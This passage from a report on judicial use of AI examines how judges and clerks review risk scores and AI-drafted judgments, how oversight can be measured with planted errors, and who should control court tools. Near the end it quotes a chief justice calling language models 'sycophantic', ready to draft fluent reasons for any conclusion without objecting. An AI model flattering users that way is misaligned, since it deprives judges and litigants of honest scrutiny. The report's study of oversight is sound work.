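The experiment tested lawyers' work, such as analysing a complaint or drafting a persuasive letter. When a lawyer misses a good argument, the opponent can exploit the mistake and the judge may notice it, but a judge's own mistake may go uncorrected unless someone appeals. The experiment does not show whether a draft would change who wins, make judges more consistent or lead them to treat groups differently. Posner and Saran's experiments do not answer these questions either, because the model decided those cases alone.

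In 2025, two US federal judges withdrew error-filled orders that their staff had drafted with generative AI. These cases show that judges sometimes rely on AI too much, but not how often. Researchers could measure this by giving judges the same case file with different AI summaries, one of which omits an important fact, and comparing their decisions.

### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

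Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, made the best-known criticism of oversight rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be able to override the tool, and others are meant to make human involvement meaningful through explanations or training.

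Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect. They are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and explanations and training do not reliably help. The policies then do harm by making a faulty tool seem acceptable. An agency and its supplier can both defend a questionable purchase by pointing to the human in charge. If something goes wrong, the blame may fall on an official who had no realistic chance of catching the error.

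The courtroom studies support part of Green's argument. If most judges' overrides are no better than random, as Angelova and colleagues found, the right to override is a poor safeguard against a bad score. The Kentucky result is worse, because the judges' unequal overrides added a bias. In Dane County, however, the judge was more accurate than the tool would have been alone. The studies do not show judges deferring to the tool, but Green's argument does not depend on deference. A judge who often rejects the tool's advice may still reject good advice and follow bad advice.

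One reply is that judges also make many mistakes without a tool. Dyevre describes a study by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) in which judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as those with a 48% risk. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offences and detain low-risk people accused of serious ones. In a simulation, an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people.

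These figures do not show what would happen if judges received the algorithm's advice, because they were calculated as if courts followed it. They also seem to conflict with the Dane County results, in which the tool alone did worse than the judge, but the tools were different. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a sophisticated model for their study, whereas the PSA is a short points system.

Without the tool, judges may also anchor on something else. Dyevre cites a 1975 study in which judges claimed to consider many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A score that leads judges to rely less on that recommendation could be an improvement, even if they do not examine the score very critically.

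Another reply is that courts can design the review better, for example by controlling when judges see the advice. This is plausible, but the improvement may be small. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that it would have been best to show the Dane County judge the PSA only when the scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on. Following that rule would have reduced errors by about one percentage point.

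Green does not want to remove people from decisions. He proposes that an agency should first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then be able to review and approve the proposal. The first step seems right for courts. A court that relies on its judges to catch a tool's errors should have some evidence that they can, especially as testing this is not very expensive compared with the software.

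### Too much trust or too little?

There is much stronger evidence that judges disregard risk scores or follow them unevenly than that they follow them blindly. The stronger evidence comes from two randomised trials and large studies in two states. Judges seem most likely to reject advice when it conflicts with their usual practice or their view of what a sentence is for. They probably also reject it more readily when following it could expose them to public blame. Advice to release someone often meets all three conditions.

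This uneven use can be as harmful as too much trust. If judges mostly follow recommendations to detain people but reject recommendations to release them, the tool will increase detention even if its recommendations are balanced. A court should therefore record overrides in both directions and compare them between judges and between groups of defendants.

Over-reliance is more likely when the person checking is busy, has not yet formed an opinion and cannot easily see what the tool left out. Clerks who approve sorted letters in bulk are in this position, and so are judges who receive a fluent draft in an undefended claim. According to Dyevre, general research on automation bias suggests that workload and individual ways of thinking affect how people respond to advice. The evidence for over-reliance when clerks approve letters in bulk or judges review drafts is much weaker than the evidence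 on risk scores, but it would be unwise to assume that judges will be as willing to disregard a summary as they have been to disregard a score.

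## Designing a review that catches the tool's errors

CEPEJ wants judges to review all AI output thoroughly before they use it in a decision. To find omissions, a judge with 40 draft default judgments has to check each one against the case file, because reading the drafts alone won't reveal what they leave out. A draft that omits the homeowner's letter reads just as well as one in a case where the homeowner never wrote.

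*Keeping an Eye on AI*, a 2026 framework, divides human oversight into monitoring and intervention. The legal right to override a tool covers only intervention. Monitoring is harder and depends on what the reviewer sees, in what order and for how long.

### The Los Angeles default-judgment study

The Los Angeles County Superior Court handles up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt collection cases, and its research attorneys spend about four minutes on each. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build a tool for reviewing these requests. They first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to companies that buy unpaid debts. In 4% of them, a major defect, such as the debt being too old, should have prevented the judgment. In 10% the award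 should have been smaller, and 32% contained errors that the claimant should have corrected before judgment.

The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to check seven legal requirements, such as whether the evidence supports the claimed balance. For each one, it picks out relevant quotations and tables, and ordinary text matching confirms that they appear in the file. After that check, the model recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" with a short explanation, but the tool does not draft the judgment. The user can click on a citation to see the original page.

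In the study, 66 law students each had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. They all worked through the same checklist, but only a randomly chosen group saw the tool's recommendations. Averaged across requirements, students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate (a relative gain of 6.0%) and took 25.9% less time.

The tool helped most when students had to find the answer in a long file. Their accuracy on the balance of the debt rose from 86% to 95%. Accuracy on whether the claimant had requested more than the original claim allowed barely changed, from 90% to 91%, but students with the tool caught many more excessive requests, which protects defendants. The claimant had asked for too much in 18 of each group's 204 reviews. Students without the tool noticed this 11 times and students with it 17 times, although those with the tool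 also rejected slightly more of the valid requests.

The students with the tool caught nine of the 11 defects that should have prevented judgment altogether, compared with eight for those without it. The students with the tool also wrongly rejected fewer valid cases, so part of the overall gain went to the debt buyers. Both groups missed three of the six cases in which the claimant had not properly shown how it came to own the debt.

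Students with the tool caught most of its mistakes, but they accepted some that students without it would probably have avoided. On most requirements they did slightly better than the tool alone, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the study does not establish how much the human review added.

Worledge and colleagues point out that the students were new to the work, used the tool for only a few hours and had more time than court staff. The students without the tool also seemed stricter than the court, which had rejected none of 92 sampled requests although six had major defects. The checklist may partly explain this. A court could therefore try a checklist and six more minutes per case before buying software, but with 30,000 cases a year, the extra time would add up to 3,000 hours. The researchers are planning a year-long study in the court itself.

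### How many errors must a reviewer catch?

Suppose a tool drafts 200 judgments and gets ten (5%) wrong. Without the tool, the court would have got six (3%) wrong. The table shows how many wrong judgments the court issues at different levels of review.

| Share of wrong drafts the reviewer corrects | Wrong judgments | Wrong judgments if the reviewer also spoils 2% of correct drafts |
|---|---|---|
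| 60% | 4 | about 8 |
| 40% | 6 | about 10 |
| 20% | 8 | about 12 |

If the reviewer never spoils a correct draft, she has to catch 40% of the errors just to match unaided work. The last column adds the mistakes that people tend to forget. With N drafts, an error rate e, a catch rate c and a share w of correct drafts that the reviewer wrongly changes, the number of wrong judgments is

N × [e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w]

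The example has 190 correct drafts, so even a careful reviewer who catches 60% of the errors loses the whole benefit if she introduces errors into two of the correct drafts.

The catch rate also varies with the type of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people online to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants corrected 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the rules to spot. If five of the ten wrong drafts contain copying errors and five contain legal errors, such as the unfair interest term in the builder's contract, reviewers with similar catch rates would miss about one copying error and three or four legal ones.

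The calculation ignores how serious each error is and how much time the review takes. It also treats the catch rate as fixed, although a judge who has just read 50 good drafts may check the next one less carefully. (Beck and colleagues found no such effect after three correct answers, but three is not many.)

Good reviewers cannot always make up for a worse tool. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first reading by an AI than one by a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% versus 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

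A court needs its own figures for this calculation. The Los Angeles court is also testing Learned Hand, a commercial tool that drafts tentative rulings. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reports that the company says it tests for accuracy and bias, but that it has not published the results. Court officials would not describe in detail how they will decide whether the tool is safe enough for criminal and family cases.

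### Recording a view before seeing the draft

Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles district attorney, told the Los Angeles Times (2026) that even a law clerk's suggested ruling "greatly influences" a judge who has not yet taken a position. This is the anchoring effect, which Dyevre lists among the biases that researchers have found in judges and jurors. One remedy is for the judge to read the file and record a provisional view before seeing the tool's draft. In a default case, she might record whether she would refuse the claim, ask for more evidence or grant it, and for what amount.

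In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether people make better decisions when they judge a case before seeing an AI's answer. The participants, 150 members of the public in Spain, read witness statements in three criminal cases and judged how likely each defendant was to be guilty. A supposed AI gave the right answer in two cases and the wrong one in the third. In the third, 66% of those who judged before seeing the AI's answer were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first.

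However, the people who judged first then saw the AI's answer and could change their minds, and only 43% of them gave the right final verdict. In the other group, who confirmed or changed the AI's answer, 34% were right, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Judging first clearly improved people's initial verdicts, but much of the benefit disappeared before the final decision.

The software should therefore keep the provisional view on the screen beside the draft. If the judge revises her view towards the draft, the software could show her the pages that support each version and ask her to write a sentence on what changed her mind. The CEPEJ Guidelines rule out requiring judges to explain why they depart from a tool, but they do not mention requiring judges to explain why they abandoned their own view to follow it. This idea needs testing, since judges might learn to record vague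 provisional views.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) report an experiment with 199 people in which steps that forced them to think reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. The steps were most helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such steps failed. Users also tend to find the most effective versions frustrating, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

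The main drawback of requiring judges to form a provisional view before seeing the tool's output is the time it takes. A judge who has already read the file and decided the case saves only the typing. A court could limit the requirement to cases where someone may lose a home, cases involving a consumer contract, and a random sample of the others.

### Links to the file and signs of uncertainty

Linking each of the tool's statements to a page of the file makes checking faster. CEPEJ wants systems to be able to show the source of every statement they generate. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

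Links probably help most with simple facts. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. A judge can follow a link and check the date of the last payment in seconds, but no single page shows whether the interest term is fair.

Links also lead only to what the tool found. If the draft omits the homeowner's letter, all its citations may still be correct. The screen should therefore also list the documents the draft does not cite, with the defendant's most recent letters at the top.

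A tool can also show how uncertain it is. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on house prices in which displaying a model's confidence helped people trust it more appropriately, but *Artificial intelligence in the psychologist's toolkit* warns that clinicians may rely too much on systems that give numerical confidence scores. A label of "94% confident" is useful only if the court has checked that such answers are right about 94% of the time. Stating the specific problem, such as "no proof of delivery found", is probably safer. CEPEJ similarly recommends alerts for content that the system cannot verify against authoritative legal databases.

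Courts should not choose a review display based on whether reviewers like it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned a display for checking an AI system's work. With the new display, users found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

### Planting known errors

A court can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by giving them drafts it knows are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a similar test in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated and its error rate was high, so these figures do not predict what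 judges would do, but they do show that professional experience is not enough protection.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a procedure for scientific work that a court could adapt. Someone works out the right answer independently and keeps a verified copy, then introduces a single known error. The court should plant the errors in copies of closed files, and its software should block judgments made in the test from going out. Judges should agree to the test in advance, because they could reasonably object if a ministry tested them in secret.

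One judge will rarely see enough planted errors for a reliable score. If a court's judges together catch 12 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%, which just includes the 40% needed in the example. If they catch 30 of 50, the range is about 46% to 72%.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) adds that planted errors measure only how well people detect the kinds of error someone thought to plant. A court that plants only wrong dates will not learn whether its reviewers catch errors about unfair contract terms. Courts should base planted errors on those found through complaints, appeals and random checks of real cases, and should include omissions.

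### Review time and caseload

The evidence for a minimum review time as a safeguard is weak. Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between time and accuracy. When they accounted for other factors, people who spent longer missed fewer errors but also changed more correct answers. A judge can also leave a draft open without reading it. A minimum is more useful for identifying reviews that were too short to be real than for making reviews careful.

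Caseload targets probably matter more. The average file in the Los Angeles study had about 55 pages, so an attorney with four minutes per file has less than five seconds a page. The research assistants who marked the same files for the study took 14.1 minutes per case. A reviewer working at that pace finishes about four cases an hour, compared with 15 at the court's pace.

A tool that cuts review time by 25.9% lets the same staff handle about 35% more cases. If the court raises its target by that much, the reviewers gain no time for checking. Research that Beck and colleagues cite suggests that anchoring gets stronger when people have less time. CEPEJ's advisory board warns against encouraging users, even indirectly, to accept AI proposals uncritically, and a high daily target could encourage this. A court should time careful reviews of a sample of files and use the results to set its targets.

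### CEPEJ's safeguards for disagreement

The CEPEJ Guidelines contain three rules that make it easier for a judge to disagree with a tool. The judge may opt out of receiving suggestions, she need not justify departing from them, and developers should not design the model to be as persuasive as possible.

The opt-out has little value if a judge who uses it must still meet a target based on the tool's speed. Opting out also makes the tool harder to evaluate. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, some radiologists used the AI software to read the cases it had marked as normal, then switched to other software for the rest. A simple comparison of cases read with and without AI would have set easy cases against difficult ones. A court should therefore record whether a judge opted out before or after seeing the tool's output.

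CEPEJ's rule on reasons is harder to assess. Beck and colleagues required some participants to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's answer. These participants made fewer corrections and let more errors through, which supports the rule. But they also changed fewer correct answers, and their overall accuracy did not fall. A duty to give reasons might likewise discourage bad overrides as well as good ones, which is a real argument against the rule because many bail judges' overrides of risk scores were no better than random.

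The rule also removes a useful record. If judges reject 30 of 200 drafts, the court cannot tell whether the tool misread the contracts, the judges preferred different wording, or some of them treated certain defendants more harshly. The supplier will not know what to fix. The judgment must still give reasons, but these explain the result and rarely mention what was wrong with the draft.

On balance the rule seems right for judges. Independence matters most when a judge disagrees with a system that her court or ministry has paid for, and courts can recover much of the lost information in other ways. Software can compare each draft with the final judgment. An experienced colleague can then examine a random sample of accepted and rejected drafts and note whether the tool or the judge made a mistake. Judges could also choose a reason from a short list if they wished. The argument from independence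 is much weaker for clerks, so a court could reasonably require them to give a reason when they change how a tool has sorted a document.

The rule on persuasion is vague, because any clear and well-organised draft is somewhat persuasive. A court could start by changing the order in which the screen presents information. The Los Angeles tool shows its recommendation with a tick, then the explanation, and then the quotations from the file. Putting the quotations first would let the reviewer form a view before seeing the recommendation. Learned Hand can use samples of a judge's own writing, according to the Los Angeles Times. This saves editing, but a judge may find it harder to question reasoning that sounds like her own.

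### Signs of rubber-stamping

A court can often find signs in its ordinary records that judges or clerks may be approving the tool's output without checking it, though each sign can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What the court can check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers change almost no drafts | The cases are simple and the tool is good | How many drafts are wrong in a random sample |
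| Reviews last only a few seconds | The judge read the file earlier | When she opened the documents |
| Nobody opens the linked pages | The judge works from a paper file | Whether she catches planted omissions |
| Edits affect only style | The amounts and reasons were right | Whether anyone ever corrects an amount or a legal ground |
| Approvals come in batches | The judge reviews all day and signs in the evening | The time she spent on each case before signing |

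When reviewers change almost none of a tool's ratings, they may not be checking them properly. Agudo and colleagues discuss RisCanvi, a tool that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, and cite a report that officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. Yet only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. A high-risk rating can still be useful if other prisoners reoffend even less often, but officials who knew this figure would probably question the tool more. The system doesn't show them the figure, and it lets them simply confirm or change the rating, so they never have to give a view of their own.

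Requiring judges to edit drafts would not ensure that they catch errors. Los Angeles judges who use Learned Hand must "review and edit" each draft before they adopt it, but changing a comma would technically count as an edit. A reviewer's confidence is also a poor guide to whether the review caught the errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI system that wrote computer programs. They were often very confident while missing hidden defects, and some had run checks that were too general to reveal them. Similarly, a judge who clicks on every link may look thorough in the records without having compared the draft with the linked sources.

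When several signs appear together, the court should first reduce the number of cases per reviewer and repeat the planted-error test. If reviewers still catch too few errors to match the accuracy of unaided work, the court should stop showing them drafts and use the tool only to find documents.

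## Who controls the tools and what judges may use them for

A court may find that its reviewers miss too many errors. It can stop showing them drafts only if it controls the software, and often it doesn't, because a justice ministry bought or built the system or a company hosts it. Someone has to approve a tool before judges use it, choose its settings, change it later and, if necessary, switch it off.

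A tool's settings matter as much as its approval. They determine whether a draft opens automatically or only on request, whether the recommendation appears before the evidence, and which letters count as a defence. Changing one setting could affect thousands of cases, and most judges would not notice.

### Why independence is at stake

Courts need independence from the government partly because the government is often a party to their cases, including prosecutions, tax disputes and visa appeals. Suppose a ministry shortens the AI summaries of asylum claims by half. It may only want to save the judges time, but details that support an applicant's story may disappear from the first thing the judge reads. The ministry could then influence the decision without telling the judge how to decide, and the applicant would have no way of finding out.

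The system's logs can also show how fast each judge works and how often she rejects a draft. A ministry with influence over budgets or promotions could use these figures to pressure judges. Some judges might accept more drafts merely because they suspect they are being monitored.

Ministries have long paid for court buildings, clerks and case management software, and judges have generally remained independent. That record is fair evidence that a ministry can supply a tool for numbering pages without threatening judicial independence, but it is much weaker evidence for a tool that proposes the reasons for a judgment.

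A company that supplies an AI tool to a court has different interests from the court's. It may hold draft judgments on its servers, replace the underlying model, raise the price or withdraw the product. A court that has relied on the tool for five years may find it hard to stop using it.

CEPEJ's Guidelines on generative AI protect courts better against companies than against ministries. They recommend that open-source models run on infrastructure under the exclusive control of "judicial authorities or governmental entities", and accept collaboration with the supplier for commercial models. Running an open-source model on a ministry's own server would meet this recommendation, regardless of who chooses the model's settings.

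### England and Wales, Spain and the United States

Under the October 2026 position statement for England and Wales, a central steering group is the "sole route for oversight" of the development, piloting and deployment of AI tools, Legal Cheek reports. As part of this group, the lead judge for AI, Sir Colin Birss, considers new products and pilots. The group also hears concerns about tools already in use.

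A judge who discovers a fault therefore knows whom to tell, and the group can warn every court, but a mistaken approval also affects every court. Judges who are independent of ministers may still not be independent of senior judges. A junior judge may find it awkward to refuse a tool that the incoming head of civil justice supports. The justice ministry also keeps some control, because judges' staff need approval from its agency, HM Courts and Tribunals Service, to use AI on official laptops.

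In Spain, the justice ministry and the regions with powers over justice provide most of the software, and the judges' governing body, the General Council of the Judiciary (Consejo General del Poder Judicial), audits what judges use. According to the council's *Instrucción 2/2026, sobre la utilización de sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the ministry and regions are developing several tools that draft judgments. A preliminary bill that the government approved in March 2025 would make a department of the council the supervisory authority for high-risk court AI under the AI Act.

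The council's own documentation centre has helped with some of the drafting projects, so the council may end up auditing its own work. The clause on audits also sets no deadline, so it is unclear whether judges can start using a tool before the council has examined it.

A right to audit software does not include a right to change it. Under an agreement published in the official gazette in February (BOE, 2026), the ministry keeps the intellectual property in the court software it supplies to a region, including updates. The agreement is not specific to AI, but a court using software on these terms would have to ask the ministry to change a setting.

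In the United States, Wu found that courts and judges have often decided individually whether to adopt AI. The federal courts received interim guidance on 31 July 2025, which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts describes as "general, non-technical suggestions" on using, buying and securing AI tools. FedScoop reports that the guidance allows the use of AI. The federal judiciary has contracts with Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis. Learned Hand, the company whose drafting tool Los Angeles is testing, says that trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court also use its product.

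States differ in how much say each court has over its own AI policy. *Rule and Standard for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court-Related Work* (Hill, 2025), presented to California's judicial council, sets out a rule that required every court that did not ban generative AI to adopt its own policy by 15 December 2025. The rule covers all work by court staff, but covers judges only when they are not deciding cases. New York chose a single interim policy for every function and device in the state's courts (New York State Unified Court System, *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use*, 2025).

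Local adoption protects a judge from control by a distant ministry but not by a supplier, because a small county court has little bargaining power. It also means two people with similar cases in the same courthouse may be treated differently, depending on whether their judge uses AI.

Judges elsewhere are trying to get involved earlier. In Victoria, Australia, a committee set up by the heads of the courts is writing a framework for acquiring and using AI. Chief Justice Niall, in a speech published by the Supreme Court of Victoria (2026), expects a "court centred framework" to best protect what is distinctive about courts. The European network of judicial councils has also been working on guidelines for its members, and the report by Treige, Dragusin and colleagues (2026) includes a section on building technology for the judiciary.

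In Italy, the justice ministry ran a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot and obtained technical assurances from Microsoft. The judges' council then updated its recommendations in light of the results, Il Sole 24 Ore reports. Coming late put the council at a disadvantage, because it could comment on the ministry's choice but the ministry had already run the trial and negotiated with Microsoft.

A reasonable compromise would let a ministry pay for a tool and run the servers, while a body of judges approves the tool, controls every setting that affects what a judge sees, and can suspend it. Figures on individual judges should stay within the courts. The power to suspend must also work in practice. If only a ministry technician can switch the tool off, a fault that a judge finds on Friday evening may affect cases until Monday.

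### The contract with the supplier

CEPEJ wants commercial generative AI to enter the courts only through formal contracts between public authorities and suppliers. For a system built in-house, an internal policy does the same job. Paragraph 30 of the Guidelines lists what either should contain:

- Strict rules on data, with no unauthorised transfers. These stop the supplier from passing case files to a subcontractor that the court has never heard of.
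- Destruction of the data after a fixed period. Otherwise, medical reports from a closed case could remain on a company's servers for years, where hackers might find them.
- A ban on retraining models with court data unless the court expressly agrees. This keeps confidential facts and draft judgments out of products that the supplier sells to others, including law firms that appear before the court.
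- A clear division of liability for data breaches and system failures, so that the court and the supplier cannot simply blame each other.
- Compliance with national and European data protection law. This prevents a foreign supplier from offering only the protection that its own country requires.
- Regular security audits and penetration tests, in which experts try to break into the system. They may find a weakness before a criminal does.
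- Open procedures for responding to incidents, so that the court does not learn about a leak from a newspaper.
- Continuing involvement of the people affected, for example through public consultations and oversight committees. Without this, only the buyer and the supplier may ever discuss how the tool works.

Most of these terms protect data and would do little to stop a faulty update from misfiling a homeowner's defence. The contract also has to protect the court against untested updates. It should let the court take its data and settings in a usable form if it leaves, because otherwise the supplier can raise the price knowing that the court cannot switch.

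It also matters who signs the contract with the supplier. CEPEJ refers to "public authorities", which could mean the ministry alone. If only the ministry signs, the contract should let the courts see its terms, report breaches and insist on a suspension, because a supplier's promise is of little use to judges if only the ministry can enforce it.

### What five sets of rules allow

The table compares five sets of rules on what judges may do with the tools they have. The row for England and Wales uses the October 2025 guidance, reproduced in full in EIN's *Judiciary issues new guidance on the use of artificial intelligence*, and the 2026 position statement. Quebec's four levels of court set out a joint position in the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, which their chief judges signed in August 2026. The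 Victorian row uses the Supreme Court of Victoria's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence by Judicial Officers* (2026), and the Spanish row uses the council's instruction. The American row combines the interim guidance with what judges actually do.

| | Research | Summaries | Drafting reasons | Approved tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Poor for finding new law, but useful as a reminder of familiar law | Allowed, but the judge must still read the documents | No express ban, but a tool must not displace the judge's reasoning | Public chatbots for public information only; one group oversees official tools |
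| Quebec | Only to find information in a specified document | Only if strictly descriptive | Not allowed for the analysis or the result | None exist yet |
| Victoria | Allowed as an aid | Allowed, but not as a substitute for reading the evidence | No generative AI for decision-making; no separate rule on reasons | Only court-approved tools for casework |
| Spain | Allowed | Allowed | Drafts from official systems only, as support | Only those from the justice administrations or the judicial council |
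| US federal courts | Practice varies | Practice varies | Practice varies | General advice on buying and security |

The English and Spanish rules on research conflict less than they seem to, because they largely concern different tools. The English warning is mostly about public chatbots, which do not answer from authoritative legal databases. Spain's permission covers only official systems, which may be linked to a case-law database.

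Quebec's rule on summaries is the most ambitious. It allows AI to help only with descriptive selection (reporting who said or wrote what, and in what order), not with normative selection (deciding what is relevant, decisive or credible). The aim is sensible, but a tool cannot shorten the homeowner's letter without treating some sentences as more relevant than others. The distinction works better for a chronology, where the guidelines require the judge to identify the facts first.

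Quebec's permitted uses are also narrower in practice than they appear. Judges may not enter confidential or identifying data, and should not enter notes on a pending case. According to an appendix, very little material connected with a judge's deliberations falls outside the protected categories. For example, a judge who wanted a summary of a witness's testimony would first have to remove everything that could identify the witness, which might take longer than writing the summary herself.

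### Is drafting the reasons part of deciding?

Quebec's guidelines are framed as recommendations, but under them a judge "must not" use AI if doing so has the purpose or effect of formulating the reasons for a decision. In a 2026 press release from the Cour supérieure du Québec, *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, the chief judges added that generative AI could not carry out the act of judging even in part.

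Judges in Quebec may not use AI even to correct the language of a draft judgment. In England, Justice Birss uses it for a similar task. According to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026), he finishes a judgment, uploads it to the judiciary's secure chatbot and asks for inconsistencies. The tool is not always right, but it often suggests ways to make the text clearer. He hinted that having AI write a ruling from scratch would go too far.

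Security explains part of this difference, since Quebec's judges have no approved tool. But it does not explain the ban on drafting reasons, and the province's Superior Court was less strict a year earlier. *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project* (Millán, 2025) reported that about 20 judges could use AI for research, translation and draft judgments, but not for deciding or deliberating. The court evidently saw drafting and deciding as separate then. According to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026), the judges became more concerned after press reports that a Quebec decision cited cases that did not exist.

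Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas judge, still separates deciding from drafting: he sometimes has AI draft a ruling, but only after he has decided. He and five co-authors wrote *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025), which gives guidelines for American judges and their staff. Samantha Jessner in Los Angeles and Christopher Patterson in Florida told Wu that they too decide first and then edit the tool's draft. Patterson adds facts, case law and findings to the draft, which he says is faster than starting with a blank page.

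The best argument for Quebec's view is that writing can expose a bad conclusion. Suppose the judge in the builder's case decides that the homeowner must pay all 1,800 euros because she accepted the work. When the judge starts to explain this, she has to address the March conversation about the loose tiles. She may find she has no good answer and change the result.

If the judge instead tells a tool to draft reasons for full payment, it will probably supply an answer, perhaps that the complaint was too vague to count. The paragraph may be well written and cite a real case. But the tool could have written an equally fluent paragraph for the homeowner, so the draft gives the judge almost no evidence that the result is right.

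Other common arguments against using AI to write reasons are weaker. An earlier version of Victoria's guidelines excluded AI from preparing reasons because AI does not reason, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*. Blake (2026), in *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, reports that a Quebec court, in setting aside an arbitrator's award, considered AI's logic too rigid for decisions that require discretion. These are good reasons not to let a tool decide, but they apply less clearly to a judge who has already exercised her discretion and wants help explaining how.

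The obvious objection to Quebec's position is that judges have long signed opinions drafted by their clerks. If those judges decided their cases properly, writing the reasons is not essential to deciding. Anyone who accepts clerks' drafts but not AI drafts has to explain what a clerk contributes that AI does not.

A plausible explanation is that a clerk who cannot write sound reasons for a decision can tell the judge, so the clerk's attempt to write tests the conclusion much as the judge's own attempt would. A language model seldom objects, and Niall described such models as "sycophantic". Rodriguez already asks AI to identify weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument. A judge could similarly ask for the best case against her own decision before requesting a draft. This might provide some of the scrutiny a clerk does, but it needs testing.

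Birss offered another defence in 2023, after using ChatGPT for part of a judgment. He said that it had done a task he was about to do himself, and that he knew the answer well enough to recognise an acceptable one. This is convincing for a paragraph on settled law, but less so for disputed facts, where the danger is that the judge has not noticed something in the file.

There seems to be no direct evidence on how often writing the reasons for a decision changes a judge's mind. Researchers could give judges a file with a fact that undermines the obvious result, ask for a provisional decision, and then have half of them write the reasons and half edit an AI draft. If the judges who wrote the reasons changed their decisions much more often than those who edited a draft, Quebec's rule would have strong support.

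Until then, the answer should probably depend on how much the parties dispute. In an undefended invoice claim, most courts use standard wording, and the judge does little thinking while filling it in. Once she has checked the contract terms and decided, an AI draft adds little risk. In a contested case, she should herself write at least the findings on disputed facts and the response to the losing side's main argument, because a wrong conclusion is most likely to show there. AI could still draft the history of the proceedings, subject to the same checks as any other summary.

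Spain's rules allow a similar division but do not require it. A judge may use a draft ruling from an official system as support, but working drafts must not replace her own writing of the ruling. Victoria's current guidelines ban generative AI from "judicial decision-making" and then describe judges as reaching decisions and, where appropriate, giving reasons. A judge could read the ban as including or excluding the writing of reasons, so a court that writes its own policy should state whether judges may use AI to write reasons.

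### Public chatbots and other unapproved tools

A Spanish case shows why courts worry about unapproved tools. A provincial court judge uploaded all the documents in a case to ChatGPT, used it to draft the judgment and forgot to delete his questions from the text. According to apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT* (2026), the official bringing the disciplinary case proposed a 15-day suspension and a fine of 501 euros, while the prosecution service saw no disciplinary offence. The disciplinary commission of Spain's judicial council (CGPJ) had not ruled by mid-May.

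Entering the case file into the chatbot may have been more harmful than using the draft it produced. CEPEJ warns that commercial chatbots outside official channels may send data abroad, mainly to the United States, and make it available for retraining, after which the court has lost control of it. This is harder to undo than a bad paragraph, which other judges can correct on appeal, because nobody can be confident of retrieving a child's medical history from a company's training data.

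Spain and Victoria restrict judges to approved tools for casework. Spanish judges who break the rules may face discipline, according to a summary from the Universidad de los Andes' *Instruction on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. England and Wales allow public chatbots but tell judges to treat anything they type as "published to all the world". Judges there should use work devices, turn off the chat history and report any accidental disclosure of confidential information.

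The Spanish rule is clearer, and it suits a country that supplies tools. Where the court offers nothing useful, a ban may lead judges to use chatbots secretly at home. More than a quarter of the American federal judges who answered the 2025 survey had used ChatGPT in their work. The Spanish judge's colleagues found out only because he left his questions in the judgment, so disciplinary cases probably reveal a small part of the problem. An approved tool that works well is likely to prevent more unapproved use than a threat of suspension.

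The Canadian Judicial Council (2024) observed that ordinary software increasingly includes generative AI, and that some judges may be using it without realising. A court that allows only approved tools therefore has to check its word processor and search engine after each update and turn off any features it has not approved.

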